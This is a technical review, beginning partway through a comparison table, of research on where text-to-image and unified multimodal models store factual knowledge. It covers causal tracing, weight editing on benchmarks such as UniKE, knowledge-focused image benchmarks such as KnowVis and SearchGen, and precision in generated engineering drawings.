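| U-Net, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | restoring states after noise | many layers, varying by attribute | – | objects, styles, colours, actions |
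| U-Net, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | prompt swap | two neighbouring cross-attention layers | whole prompt | styles, objects, two facts |
| PixArt-α, SANA, FLUX | prompt swap | a varying number of blocks | whole prompt | named styles, characters, people, places and animals |

In both GPT-2 XL and CLIP's text encoder, factual knowledge about a subject has been traced to the subject's last token. In both models, a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so the last subject token is the first that can draw on the subject's whole name. The similarity may therefore reflect the direction of attention more than a shared way of storing facts.

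Training may explain part of the difference in layers. Basu and colleagues point out that CLIP's text encoder is built like GPT but was trained to match captions with images, not to predict text. It therefore never had to complete phrases such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". It could still have learned to associate a political office with the holder's face, because that helps to match captions with photographs. Its training did less to reinforce associations that pictures don't show.

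The experiments also differed in what the models had to recover. Meng and colleagues hid "Space Needle" and checked for "Seattle", which the prompt did not contain. Basu and colleagues hid "Van Gogh" and checked for Van Gogh's style. Facts in CounterFact have a subject, a relation and an object, whereas a style prompt names what the picture should show, so restoring the missing name may be enough to recover the style.

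Researchers could adapt Meng and colleagues' test with blocked MLP layers by restoring CLIP's first self-attention layer while keeping the later MLP outputs corrupted. If the style did not return, those MLP layers would be necessary for it, and the original tracing experiment would have missed their role. No such test on an image generator appears to have been published.

Another difference is that language-model studies usually restore several neighbouring MLP or attention layers together, whereas Basu and colleagues restored one layer at a time. Restoring a group of middle MLP layers in CLIP might have had a visible effect even though restoring each layer alone did not.

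The repeated denoising in diffusion models seems less important as an explanation, as does the way some of their text encoders let tokens draw on later words as well as earlier ones. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* studied LLaDA and Dream, text models with both features, which start with masked words and fill them in over several steps. Causal tracing still pointed to early-to-middle MLP layers at the last subject token, as it did in comparable models that generate text from left to right.

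The peaks in LLaDA and Dream were weaker and more spread out, even for facts on which the paired models were equally confident. Bidirectional attention can therefore make a location less distinct without removing it. This makes it a less complete explanation for DeepFloyd, where tracing found no single important state in the T5 encoder. However, restoring several T5 layers together might reveal one.

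The location in language models isn't fixed either. It can change with the wording of the prompt, as *KnowledgeDebugger* found, and with further training. According to *Moir* (2026), training a Qwen3 model to follow instructions moved its peak from layer 8 to layer 14. "The middle MLP layers" describes an average over many facts, so the image studies should be compared with that average rather than with a single exact location.

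### Tracing as a guide to editing

If tracing finds the layer where a model stores a fact, editing should work best at that layer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* tested this on GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, using 652 facts that it already completed correctly. The researchers traced each fact, edited it with ROME at various layers, and checked whether edits worked better where the tracing effect was larger.

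Tracing effects did little to predict edit success in language models. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%. At layer 6, which ROME usually edits, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13 between tracing effect and edit success.

ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But the researchers reached the same conclusion with paraphrases, prompts about similar subjects, and other editing methods. They also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and making the model give the correct answer despite a noisy subject. The last task closely resembles causal tracing, yet tracing explained only about an additional 3% of the variation. The most it explained in any test was an additional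 3.2%.

Their explanation is that information builds up over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what others contribute. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Tracing would then show which layers normally carry the information, while editing shows which layers can change the answer. The study covered short English prompts and two fairly small models, so it doesn't establish how far this holds in larger ones.

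Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested whether successful edits show where a behavior is localized, studying truthfulness rather than facts in a model with 1,024 attention heads. A standard method selected the 16 heads whose activations best separated true from false answers. With a simple editing formula, editing these heads worked clearly better than editing random ones. When they instead searched for the best possible edit, 16 random heads often worked as well as the selected ones, and about as well as fine-tuning the whole model. Of 24 heads tried individually, five were each enough on their own. In image generators, Diff-QuickFix's failure in most of CLIP's self-attention layers may likewise be due to its simple formula rather than the layers themselves.

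Later work has also questioned the need to locate each fact separately. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) compared editing each fact at its own best layer with editing a whole dataset at one fixed layer. The fixed layer usually did almost as well. On a set of biographies, edits to GPT-2 XL scored 0.89 with the best layer for each fact, 0.83 with the fixed layer, and 0.69 with a causal tracing baseline. Datta and colleagues found the fixed layer by trying edits, and showed that a layer chosen on one dataset can work on another.

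Choosing layers by tracing sometimes works about as well as the alternatives. In experiments on Gemma3, *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports a success rate of 95.2% for layers chosen by tracing, 94.8% for the last three layers and 96.0% for layers chosen separately for each input. Tracing had a larger advantage over the last three layers on one measure of generalisation, 75.0% against 70.9%.

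*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues that location does matter, but that causal tracing selects the wrong components. It distinguishes components that look up a fact from those that extract the answer for output. By its count, tracing selects a larger share of the extraction components than of the lookup components, and edits to the extraction components are less robust. This count depends on the paper's own identification of the lookup components, so it can't independently confirm that they are the right ones. A similar distinction may apply in image generators, where an edit can keep a name from reaching the image network while the appearance associated with that name remains stored elsewhere.

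The language-model results support trying edits at several layers when the only goal is to update a fact, as Arad and colleagues did for ReFACT. No image study appears to have repeated the GPT-J comparison, which measured a tracing score and an edit score for every fact at every layer. RoAD has 90 test edits and CLIP's encoder has 12 blocks, so the comparison would need only 1,080 edits for one type of layer.

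Repeated denoising raises another problem for editing methods. In LLaDA and Dream, edits worked well when the new answer was one token long but were much less reliable for longer answers. The edits were made for a fully masked answer, but generation also passed through states in which some words were already filled in. Taking these states into account when making the edit largely solved the problem. Edits to Stable Diffusion's text encoder avoid this problem because the text vectors stay the same throughout denoising. In FLUX, text vectors inside the network also depend on the unfinished picture, so an edit there might have to work across many intermediate states.

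### Editing the text side of a unified model

Unified multimodal models allow a more direct comparison, because one language model both answers questions and supplies the input for image generation. *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* introduces UniKE, a benchmark that tests whether changing a fact on the text side also changes the generated images.

Of the 2,971 edits in UniKE, 964 change a visible attribute, such as colour, material, shape, size or pattern. The other 2,007, which come from CounterFact and another text benchmark, change a relation, such as a person's occupation, a building's location or a motorcycle's maker. The image prompts contain neither the old answer nor the new one. For example, if an edit gives a peacock a floral pattern, the prompt describes only a peacock in front of a white backdrop.

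The relation edits are mostly facts in the sense used here, while the attribute edits concern visual knowledge. UniKE leaves out prompts whose subject is a general office, so it doesn't test whether an edit can change who appears as president. It also leaves out prompts that depend on recognising a little-known face.

The researchers edited Ovis-U1, BLIP3o-4B and OmniGen2 with three methods descended from ROME. MEMIT spreads its change over several MLP layers, PMET also accounts for attention when computing the change, and AlphaEdit favours directions that the model's existing inputs rarely use. All three methods changed five early-to-middle layers of the language model. The edits accumulated in the same model, so later ones could interfere with earlier ones.

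A text edit counted as successful if the model's most likely next token was the first token of the new answer. For image edits, a large vision-language model checked whether the picture met a written criterion, such as a motorcycle's logo reading "Porsche". The researchers tested image generation in two ways. In direct generation, the model received only the neutral prompt. In the other test, it first generated factual text about the subject, which then became part of the image prompt.

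| Model | Editor | Text success | New fact stated in writing | Image success, direct | Image success, after writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis-U1 | MEMIT | 59.8% | 43.6% | 8.7% | 24.4% |
| Ovis-U1 | PMET | 72.2% | 53.6% | 9.7% | 28.3% |
| Ovis-U1 | AlphaEdit | 64.7% | 44.5% | 7.4% | 20.7% |
| BLIP3o-4B | MEMIT | 68.9% | 45.5% | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| BLIP3o-4B | PMET | 76.3% | 53.2% | 18.5% | 19.3% |
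| BLIP3o-4B | AlphaEdit | 77.9% | 61.7% | 16.1% | 17.3% |
| OmniGen2 | MEMIT | 58.3% | 44.6% | 8.7% | 12.2% |
| OmniGen2 | PMET | 76.2% | 52.0% | 11.4% | 16.0% |
| OmniGen2 | AlphaEdit | 76.4% | 58.9% | 11.5% | 17.9% |

The highest text score was 91.9%, for relation edits to OmniGen2 with AlphaEdit, but only 13.2% of the images generated directly after those edits showed the new fact. The best overall image score in direct generation was 18.5%, for BLIP3o-4B edited with PMET. That combination had an overall text score of 76.3%.

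Part of this gap arises because predicting the first token of an answer is easier than stating the fact in free text. BLIP3o-4B with PMET stated the edited fact in free text for only 53.2% of edits. That figure is a fairer comparison for its image score, though the remaining gap is still large.

Writing the fact down first helped every combination of model and editor, but by very different amounts. With PMET, it raised Ovis-U1's score by 18.6 percentage points, OmniGen2's by 4.6 and BLIP3o-4B's by 0.8.

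### Attributes and relations

With PMET, relation edits were much more successful than attribute edits in text, but the difference in images was smaller:

| Model | Type of edit | Text success | Image success, direct | Image success, after writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis-U1 | attribute | 55.2% | 8.7% | 27.4% |
| Ovis-U1 | relation | 80.3% | 10.2% | 28.8% |
| BLIP3o-4B | attribute | 50.9% | 13.4% | 16.2% |
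| BLIP3o-4B | relation | 88.4% | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| OmniGen2 | attribute | 48.3% | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| OmniGen2 | relation | 89.5% | 13.1% | 19.7% |

A relation edit often replaces one name with another, which suits editors designed for statements of that kind. The result can be harder to show in a picture, because it needs a recognisable landmark, logo or uniform. Occupations were the easiest relation to show, and the creator of something was among the hardest. Among attributes, edits to size did best and edits to shape did worst.

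The researchers also tested attributes in up to four settings: the object alone, in a realistic scene, among several other objects, and in a product made from it. The attribute percentages in the main results all match whole numbers of the 959 prompts for the object alone, so they seem to cover only that setting, which is the simplest. Moving from the object alone to a realistic scene cut text success by about 70%, but the model's ability to state the new attribute in writing fell by only about 10%. Much of the edited knowledge was therefore still available, but the original test wording triggered it better than a slightly different sentence did.

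The main results don't include how often an unedited model's pictures meet the new criterion by chance, which could be fairly often for something like an occupation. They also don't include how often each model draws the new fact when a person states it correctly in the prompt. That second rate would help interpret the results for BLIP3o-4B. After editing with MEMIT, it stated the new fact in writing for 53.9% of relation edits, yet its image score was 16.5% both with and without that text. Its image network may have been unable to show many of these facts even when the prompt contained them.

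### From the language model to the image network

The three models connect text and images differently. Ovis-U1 combines vectors from the language model's last two layers and multiplies them by a fixed matrix that shrinks each from 4,096 numbers to 1,536. BLIP3o-4B adds 64 learned query tokens to the prompt and passes only their vectors to the image network. OmniGen2 passes on the last layer's vectors for all the text tokens.

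To see how much of an edit reaches the image network, the researchers compared vectors from edited and unedited models for 100 PMET edits. They measured changes in direction by

$$\Delta_{\cos}(a,b)=1-\frac{a^{\top}b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert},$$

which is zero when $a$ and $b$ point the same way. They also measured the size of the change relative to the original vectors.

| Measure | Ovis-U1 | BLIP3o-4B | OmniGen2 |
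|---|---|---|---|
| Change in direction at language model's output | 0.003 | 0.139 | 0.038 |
| Relative size of change there | 0.078 | 0.527 | 0.262 |
| Change in direction at image network's input, direct | 0.018 | 0.031 | 0.018 |
| Same, after writing | 0.154 | 0.064 | 0.092 |

The first two measures compare individual tokens, while the last two compare vectors averaged over the whole prompt, so their values aren't directly comparable. With PMET, models with larger changes at the language model's output also have better direct image scores. BLIP3o-4B has the largest change and the best score, and Ovis-U1 has the smallest change and the worst score, but three models are too few to establish a relationship.

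The paper attributes Ovis-U1's weak signal partly to its fixed matrix, which preserved between 32% and 35% of the squared length of the changes caused by editing, close to the 37.5% expected for changes in random directions. But the change was already very small before it reached the matrix. Just before the matrix, its relative size was 0.078 with PMET, and the paper gives 0.077 at the image network's input, apparently with AlphaEdit. If the two editors are comparable, the matrix shrinks the edit and the rest of the signal by about the same proportion, and the weakness arises mainly earlier, in the language model.

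The size of the change stayed nearly constant from block to block inside Ovis-U1's image network at the one denoising step tested. The network therefore didn't seem to filter out the edit, though this doesn't show what it did with the information over the whole generation.

When the fact was written down, the image network's input changed 8.6 times as much in Ovis-U1, 5.1 times as much in OmniGen2 and 2.1 times as much in BLIP3o-4B. The models rank in the same order by their gains in image success with PMET. However, adding any text to a prompt changes the prompt's average vector. Comparing the edited model's text with equally long text from the unedited model would show how much of the increase came from the new fact.

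### Separate stores or a weak connection

UniKE's results are compatible with two explanations. The language model and the image network might each store the fact, so an edit to one leaves the other unchanged. Or the image network might rely on the language model for the fact but receive too little of the edited information.

For Ovis-U1, a weak connection explains a good part of the gap. After the edit, the model could often state the new fact, and its image network could draw many of these facts once they were in the prompt, but the knowledge didn't reach the picture without that help. In BLIP3o-4B, putting the fact in the prompt made little difference, so the main problem seems more likely to be a limited ability to draw the fact or to use the longer prompt.

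Neither result rules out separate stores. An image network trained on many pictures of red apples can learn that apples are red without help from the language model. It could then draw a red apple for the prompt "an apple on a table" even after the language model's knowledge of apple colour has been edited. Adding "the apple is blue" to the prompt could override the image network's own knowledge and improve the picture, but the same improvement would occur if there were only one store, weakly connected to the image network.

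The two stages that Meng and colleagues found suggest another reason for the gap. When the prompt is "The colour of the apple is", attention brings the colour to the end of the text. A neutral image prompt doesn't single out any property, so the edited colour might be present in the language model at "apple" but never reach the vectors that the image network uses. Writing the fact down would supply that missing step.

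The goals of the editing methods may also matter. The methods tested in UniKE were designed to make a particular word more likely, not to change the image network's input in a useful way. ReFACT instead searches for an edit that produces a chosen text vector, and its edits usually changed the picture. Its forced-choice test was easier than UniKE's, but the results still show that an edit on the text side can control the picture.

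A similar edit could help explain the gap in UniKE. For each fact, researchers could record the image network's input for a prompt that states the new fact, then edit the language model so that the neutral prompt produces a similar input. If the pictures changed, the original edits had failed because of the input they produced for the image network. To test whether the image network also has its own copy of the fact, researchers would have to change its weights while keeping the text vectors fixed, and check whether the old answer still appeared when the prompt didn't mention that answer.

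## Testing generated images for factual knowledge

Anyone can prompt a generator and check its pictures, even if the model is closed. Such tests measure whether a system depicts a fact correctly, wherever the fact comes from. They are also useful with open models, because tracing a fact has little point if the model never gets it right.

### Missing and unused facts

If an image generator draws someone other than the president for the prompt "the President of the United States", it may be unable to draw the president's face, or it may not have stored which person holds the office. It may also have stored this fact but not use it for this prompt.

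A second prompt that gives the president's name narrows down the cause of the error. If the right face appears, the model can draw the person but failed to link the first prompt's description to them. If the wrong face appears again, the model probably lacks the face too.

The second prompt supplies the link, so it can't show whether the system lacks the link or has it but didn't use it. To find out, researchers need other prompts that leave out the name, such as "the American head of state giving a speech". If one of these reliably produces the right person, the system has the link somewhere.

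A unified multimodal model can also write the fact down before drawing, as in the UniKE tests, so the name comes from the model rather than the user. *EruDiff* reports scores for one such model, BAGEL, on WISE, a benchmark of 1,000 prompts that require world knowledge. BAGEL scored 0.52 when it drew directly and 0.70 when it reasoned in text first. Some of that gain may come from more detailed descriptions, but the gain suggests that BAGEL often fails to use knowledge it has.

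### Ten generators on KnowVis

*KnowVis* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten image generators on two benchmarks. One of these, the Skill-Tree Benchmark, has 1,622 prompts about 240 narrow points of knowledge. One prompt is for a torii gate at the entrance to a Japanese shrine. A vision-language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, checks whether the picture shows a gate with two pillars and a crossbar, whether the gate looks like a torii and not, say, a Chinese archway, and whether it stands at a shrine. Gemini receives notes on the correct answer and sometimes a reference photograph.

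A picture passes only if it meets every required check:

$$S=\prod_{i=1}^{N} r_i ,$$

where $N$ is the number of required checks and $r_i$ is 1 if the picture passes check $i$ and 0 if it fails. This is a strict rule. In a sample of 50 prompts, there were about six required checks per prompt. A generator with an independent 80% chance of passing each of six checks would pass only 26% of prompts, so a low score doesn't mean that most of the details are wrong.

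The Generalized Benchmark has 550 more open-ended prompts. In one, an adult near the hinge of a door and a child far from the hinge push from opposite sides, and the door stays still. The score is the share of required checks that the picture passes. Additional checks measure how much relevant knowledge the picture adds, and people rate its quality, aesthetics and overall usefulness.

For the ranking, Yu and colleagues used 240 Skill-Tree prompts that had played no part in developing the judge's instructions. They repeated the judging with the same model and with two others:

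| Generator | Original judge | Same judge again | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Seedream 5.0 Lite | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Recraft V4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Qwen-Image 2.0 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Wan 2.7 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| FLUX.2 Pro | 7 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Seedream 4.5 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Kling Image 3.0 Omni | 9 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
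| Midjourney V7 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 |

The top two places stay the same across judges, but the order in the middle changes. On a larger set of 480 pictures, the original judge's pass-or-fail decisions matched people's 88.1% of the time. When the same model judged the pictures again, its decisions matched 83.5% of the time.

Yu and colleagues work at KlingAI, whose model ranked ninth. They archived the images in April 2026, so the ranking omits newer models such as Seedream 5.5. It also includes no OpenAI models.

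The ranking is weak evidence of what each model's weights contain. Nano Banana 2 ran with web search and image search switched on, so it could look facts up. The researchers used Qwen-Image 2.0 through a chat interface whose language model may have added details to the prompts before passing them on. A generator without such help could store as many facts in its weights and still rank lower.

Midjourney V7 had strong aesthetic ratings on the Generalized Benchmark but scored low on knowledge, so an image's attractiveness is a poor guide to its factual accuracy.

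### Objects, relations and labels

Yu and colleagues sorted the checks by what they test. Generators were usually better at including the right object than at getting relations between objects, labels, arrows or formulas right. Some models drew the right objects but showed the wrong physical relation between them.

Part of this difference may come from the judge, which agreed with people on 89.3% of checks about relations, compared with 94.5% of all checks. Label checks also measure spelling as well as knowledge, because a model may connect the right name with the right part and then misspell it. This matters especially for technical diagrams, where much of the content is in the labels.

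Most studies of where knowledge is stored test only the easier question of whether something, such as Batman or a bicycle, appears in the image. The layers that control whether an object appears may not be the ones that determine how it relates to other objects. Staniszewski and colleagues found that a few attention layers control the words written in an image, but their experiments did not test whether a correct label is attached to the correct part.

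### Spelling out the fact

To see how much explicit information helps, Yu and colleagues rewrote the 240 prompts as direct visual instructions that supplied the relevant facts. More pictures passed in every category:

| Knowledge the original prompt requires | Original prompts | Rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling how a named thing looks or works | 0.296 | 0.432 |
| Recalling something the prompt only implies | 0.333 | 0.667 |
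| Reasoning or calculation | 0.132 | 0.263 |
| All prompts | 0.271 | 0.408 |

So in some of these cases, the model could draw the correct picture but didn't draw it from the original prompt. Yu and colleagues call the analysis preliminary. Rewriting a prompt also changes which instructions the model has to follow, so the gain doesn't measure unused knowledge alone. They plan to write pairs of prompts that differ, as far as possible, only in whether they state the fact.

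The doubling for implied knowledge seems most relevant to facts such as who is president, but it probably comes from very few pictures. If each of the 240 prompts contributed one picture, the published rates are possible only if this category had three prompts, with one passing before the rewriting and two after. About 199 prompts would then belong to the first category, where the prompt names the thing to draw, so the experiment would mostly test visual knowledge.

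Even when the prompt stated the facts, 59% of the pictures failed. For those prompts, the comparison can't show whether the model had the fact, because the model couldn't produce an acceptable picture with or without the fact in the prompt. A clearer experiment would first select facts that the model draws correctly when the prompt states them, then measure how often it draws them correctly when the prompt leaves them out.

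### How CLIP-Score compares with human judgement

Yu and colleagues also tested CLIP-Score, the measure used for many of the location results, by comparing it with the share of checks that people said each picture passed. They did the same for their own judge and for VQAScore, which uses a vision-language model to rate how well a picture matches its prompt. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means that two measures order the pictures identically and 0 means that the orders are unrelated.

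| Domain | CLIP-Score | VQAScore | KnowVis judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| Formal science | −0.12 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| Human civilisation and society | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.95 |

CLIP-Score was almost unrelated to factual accuracy. A diagram of a lens with the light bending the wrong way still contains a lens and light, so it can score well. The KnowVis judge had a considerable advantage over CLIP-Score, since it answered the same questions as the human raters and had notes on the right answers, but that doesn't explain CLIP-Score's weak relationship to accuracy.

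The KnowVis result weakens some location studies more than others, depending on what they compared. Basu and colleagues used CLIP-Score thresholds to judge the images from their tracing experiments, but their captions described objects, colours, styles and actions, which CLIP recognises better than scientific relations. The KnowVis result therefore doesn't overturn their map, though it is a good reason not to map facts in the same way.

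LocoGen's search for facts is less vulnerable to CLIP's errors because it used CLIP to compare pictures with the name of the person who should appear, which only required recognising a well-known face.

Researchers who kept their generated images could score them again with specific questions, such as "Is this Joe Biden?", and see whether the same layers stand out. No study of where these models store knowledge appears to have done this for facts.

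### Teaching a model to use implicit prompts

*EruDiff* tries to close the same gap between stated and unstated facts by training the model. Its dataset, Knowledge-10K, contains 10,000 pairs of prompts, each with one prompt that implies a fact and one that states it explicitly. One pair links a description of a Chinese monkey with a blue face and golden fur to "Golden Snub-nosed Monkey". Another links "Lionel Messi's iconic moment" to a description of him lifting the World Cup. The training needs no outside images because the target is the original model's response to the explicit prompt.

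The model in training receives the implicit prompt and carries out some of the denoising steps. The method then adds noise to the unfinished picture and compares how two models would improve it. One is the model in training, which still has the implicit prompt. The other is a frozen copy of the original model, which has the explicit prompt. The training follows the gradient

$$\nabla L=-\mathbb{E}\left[\left(s_{\mathrm{expl}}(x_t,t)-s_{\mathrm{impl}}(x_t,t)\right)\frac{\partial x}{\partial\theta}\right].$$

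Here $x$ is the unfinished picture, $x_t$ is that picture with noise added up to level $t$, and $\theta$ is the weights being trained. The vector $s_{\mathrm{expl}}$ is the direction in which the frozen model would change $x_t$ to make it more likely given the explicit prompt, and $s_{\mathrm{impl}}$ is the corresponding direction for the model being trained. Where the two directions agree, the weights don't change. Early denoising steps get more training because they depend more on the prompt and affect all the later ones.

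Teaching a model a fact this way can damage its other knowledge. When a simple version of the method taught the model that Albert Einstein's favourite instrument was the violin, the model became worse at drawing Einstein. The full method therefore spends 20% of its training on prompts whose results should not change. Half of these are explicit prompts and half are nouns such as "Albert Einstein". In some experiments, a further step trains the model away from pictures that scored badly.

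After training on Knowledge-10K, FLUX.1-dev's score on WISE rose from 0.50 to 0.64. The largest gain was in cultural knowledge, from 0.48 to 0.66. On Science-T2I, a benchmark of 16 scientific phenomena, the comparison included a version in which GPT-4o rewrote the prompts:

| Model and method | Test in the training style | Test with more varied scenes |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 23.31 | 27.54 |
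| FLUX.1-dev, prompts rewritten | 32.90 | 33.19 |
| FLUX.1-dev, EruDiff | 33.70 | 34.54 |
| Qwen-Image | 25.38 | 31.56 |
| Qwen-Image, prompts rewritten | 34.52 | 37.86 |
| Qwen-Image, EruDiff | 35.43 | 38.48 |

Rewriting the prompts alone produces most of the possible improvement, so both models could already draw much of what the tests required. EruDiff's small lead over rewriting is less certain, because it used the benchmark's own scoring model to pick out the bad pictures. Without that step, FLUX.1-dev with EruDiff scored 31.99 and 32.82, slightly below its scores with rewritten prompts.

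Using CLIP-Score to pick out bad pictures gave 32.93 and 33.44. So CLIP-Score can still be a useful training signal, even though it is a poor test of whether a particular picture is correct.

*EruDiff* interprets the gains as a sign that diffusion models have a lot of latent knowledge, which the method reorganises. This is convincing for appearances, since the frozen model supplies the picture of the monkey, but less so for links such as the one between Einstein and the violin. Each training pair states a link, so a model that had never made the connection would learn it from the pair. To show that the links were already there, researchers would need to train on some facts and find large gains on unrelated facts that appeared in none of the pairs.

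The method changed only attention layers in the denoising network and left the text encoder as it was, so changes to those layers are enough to make implicit prompts work better. But as with the weight edits, the link may have been added somewhere other than where the model would normally store it.

### Which facts to learn and which to look up

Some facts can't be in the weights because they are newer than the training data. In *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) propose separating the facts a generator should learn from those it should look up. Their dataset, SearchGen, draws on requests to a commercial image platform.

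They recommend training for knowledge that is stable and fairly simple, such as the standard appearance of a character or the geometry of a flag. A system should search instead when facts change faster than developers retrain the model, when a subject is too rare to learn reliably, or when requests need a new combination of information each time. Many subjects are rare. Of the 31,537 subjects in their database, 93.1% appeared in only one prompt.

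A presidential portrait depends on who holds the office and what that person looks like. By these criteria, a well-known politician's face is stable enough for a model to learn, but the current holder of an office is better looked up.

Wang and colleagues define the boundary separately for each generator. Knowledge $k$ counts as internal to the generator if searching for it improves the pictures by less than a small amount $\epsilon$:

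$$\mathbb{E}_{p\mid k}\left[Q(p,\mathrm{search})-Q(p,\varnothing)\right]<\epsilon .$$

Here $Q$ is the quality of the picture generated for prompt $p$, with or without search results, and the average runs over prompts that require $k$. The definition is useful for deciding when to search, but it doesn't measure the knowledge stored in a generator. If a model can't draw a rare costume even with a photograph to copy, searching doesn't improve the picture, so the definition counts the costume as internal knowledge.

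Their benchmark has 651 prompts that call for outside knowledge and 100 that don't. Scores run from 0 to 100:

| Generator | No outside knowledge needed | Outside knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|
| Bagel | 49.3 | 21.5 |
| FLUX.2 Klein 4B | 51.0 | 24.1 |
| FLUX.2 Klein 9B | 57.8 | 26.7 |
| Qwen-Image | 67.4 | 27.9 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 75.0 | 65.3 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 71.1 | 71.0 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the steep drop in the open models to missing knowledge. Missing knowledge is probably the main reason, but two features of the test exaggerate its effect. They chose the 100 easier prompts partly because generators did well on them. The harder prompts also seem harder to draw, since FLUX.2 Klein 9B's score for image quality alone fell from 63.8 to 36.8.

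They attribute GPT-Image-2's steady score to live search, but note that there is no public documentation of whether the commercial systems use search internally. The scores for those systems therefore measure whole products, which may include search, rather than the image models alone.

Searching for every prompt raised the score of Qwen-Image-2, a commercial model, from 37.2 to 45.3 on prompts that needed visual references, but lowered it from 70.7 to 60.4 on prompts that needed no search. Unnecessary reference pictures sometimes led the model to replace a correct appearance with a wrong one or to copy the pictures' background and layout.

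Wang and colleagues trained the generator on prompts that included search results, then trained a separate language model to search only for information the generator still lacked. The earlier *Gen-Searcher* (2026) trained a search agent but left the generator unchanged.

The combined system raised FLUX.2 Klein 4B's score on the harder prompts from 24.1 to 31.8. Without search, the trained generator scored only 25.0, and Bagel's score rose only from 21.5 to 22.4. Wang and colleagues say that new concepts moved into the weights, but both models gained only 0.9 points without search, so probably few did. The generators mainly became better at using search results. A longer training run might teach them more, so the division between learnable and searchable facts is still largely a proposal.

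### What outputs can reveal about location

When a closed system produces a correct portrait, the knowledge could have come from the image model, a web search, or a language model that rewrote the prompt. Turning search off, where the product allows it, rules out the web search, but the pictures alone can't show which of the two models supplied the knowledge.

Comparing prompts that state the president's name with prompts that omit it can show whether the model can't draw the face or fails to link the description to it, but not where in the network the link fails. With an open model, such pairs would also work better for causal tracing than random noise does. Researchers could run both prompts from the same starting noise and copy activations from the named run into the unnamed one, one layer at a time. If a layer is the first to bring back the right face, the person's identity is available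 by that layer in the named run. To test the link itself, researchers could take facts that the model supplies without being told and look for the layer where the unnamed run first contains the same information.

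## Engineering drawings

An engineering drawing can contain dozens of dimensions, any of which could be wrong, and a workshop may discover an error only when the finished part doesn't fit. A portrait of the wrong president has a single error that most people would notice. To produce a correct drawing, a generator has to supply conventions that prompts usually leave unstated, such as dashed lines for hidden edges, and also put lines exactly where the stated dimensions require them.

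### What makes a drawing correct

A drawing of a part usually shows it from several directions, without perspective. *Ortho2CAD* (2026), a paper on turning drawings into 3D models, creates its example drawings using typical conventions. Each has front, top and right views, with solid lines for visible edges, dashed lines for hidden ones, and three dimensions for the overall size.

The views have to agree. If the front view shows a hole 30 units wide, the right view needs two dashed lines 30 units apart at the same height. The arrangement of the views also matters, because someone who mistakes one projection system for another may make a mirror image of the part. *Ortho2CAD* uses first-angle projection, which puts the top view below the front view and the right view to its left. Third-angle projection puts the top view above the front view and the right view to its right.

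Labels must be legible and belong to the right edges, and the numbers must be consistent across sheets. In computer-aided design (CAD), the file behind the drawing must also be correct. *CivilCADBench* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on construction drawings, where each line belongs to a named layer such as outline or reinforcement. Layers let an engineer select or hide everything of one kind, but they don't show in a print. When the researchers put every line of one file on a single layer, the print stayed the same, but the file's score fell from 100 to 71.8.

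### A plate that only looks right

Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026), in *GenOlympiad*, include a prompt for the front view of a flat panel 300 units wide and 200 high. It specifies thin black lines, no text and these features:

| Feature | Size | Centre |
|---|---|---|
| Two concentric circles | diameters 60 and 30 | (150, 100) |
| Four round holes | diameter 16 | (60, 50), (240, 50), (60, 150), (240, 150) |
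| Horizontal slot with rounded ends | 120 by 12 | (150, 50) |
| Two vertical slots | 12 by 70 | (110, 100), (190, 100) |
| Square cutout | 24 by 24 | (150, 150) |

The larger circle extends from 120 to 180 across the panel. The left vertical slot ends at 116 and the right one begins at 184, leaving a gap of 4 units on each side. If a generator draws the left slot 3 units too far to the right, that gap shrinks to 1 unit. Every feature would still be in roughly the right place, and the picture would probably look symmetrical at a glance, but the part would be wrong. CreativeGAN's bicycles had the same weakness.

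In an image 1,024 pixels wide, 3 units are at most about 10 pixels. A model that compresses images by a factor of 8 has one latent cell for every 8 pixels of width. A cell can encode where a line lies within it, so the grid spacing isn't a strict limit on precision, but the decoder has to recover positions more finely than the grid.

The prompt also doesn't say where the coordinates start. The square cutout is above the circles if the origin is at the bottom left, as is usual in technical drawing, but below them if it is at the top left, as in most image software. A front view alone also can't show whether the circles are the edges of a hole or of a raised ring.

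Hu and colleagues wrote this prompt as an example for the AI agent that helped them draft their benchmark. They list it among prompts that leading generators fail, but give no separate score for it.

### Scores on exact requirements

The benchmark has 801 prompts in nine categories. A picture must first pass simple checks, such as whether the requested objects are visible. For most of the harder requirements, a vision-language model marks the evidence on the picture, for example by drawing a box around each object, and a program calculates whether the requirement holds. On 117 questions that needed such marks, the automatic answers matched people's 91.5% of the time, compared with 68.4% when the same kind of model judged the picture without marks. A model that judges a diagram without marking it can therefore easily miss an error.

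The table gives the percentage of prompts for which a picture met every hard requirement, in the categories closest to technical drawing.

| System | Text | Symbols | Quantity and precision | Space and 3D | Unstated calculation | All nine categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 41.5 | 25.6 | 17.1 | 11.2 | 38.1 | 23.9 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 30.4 | 20.5 | 13.2 | 18.4 | 6.5 | 14.9 |
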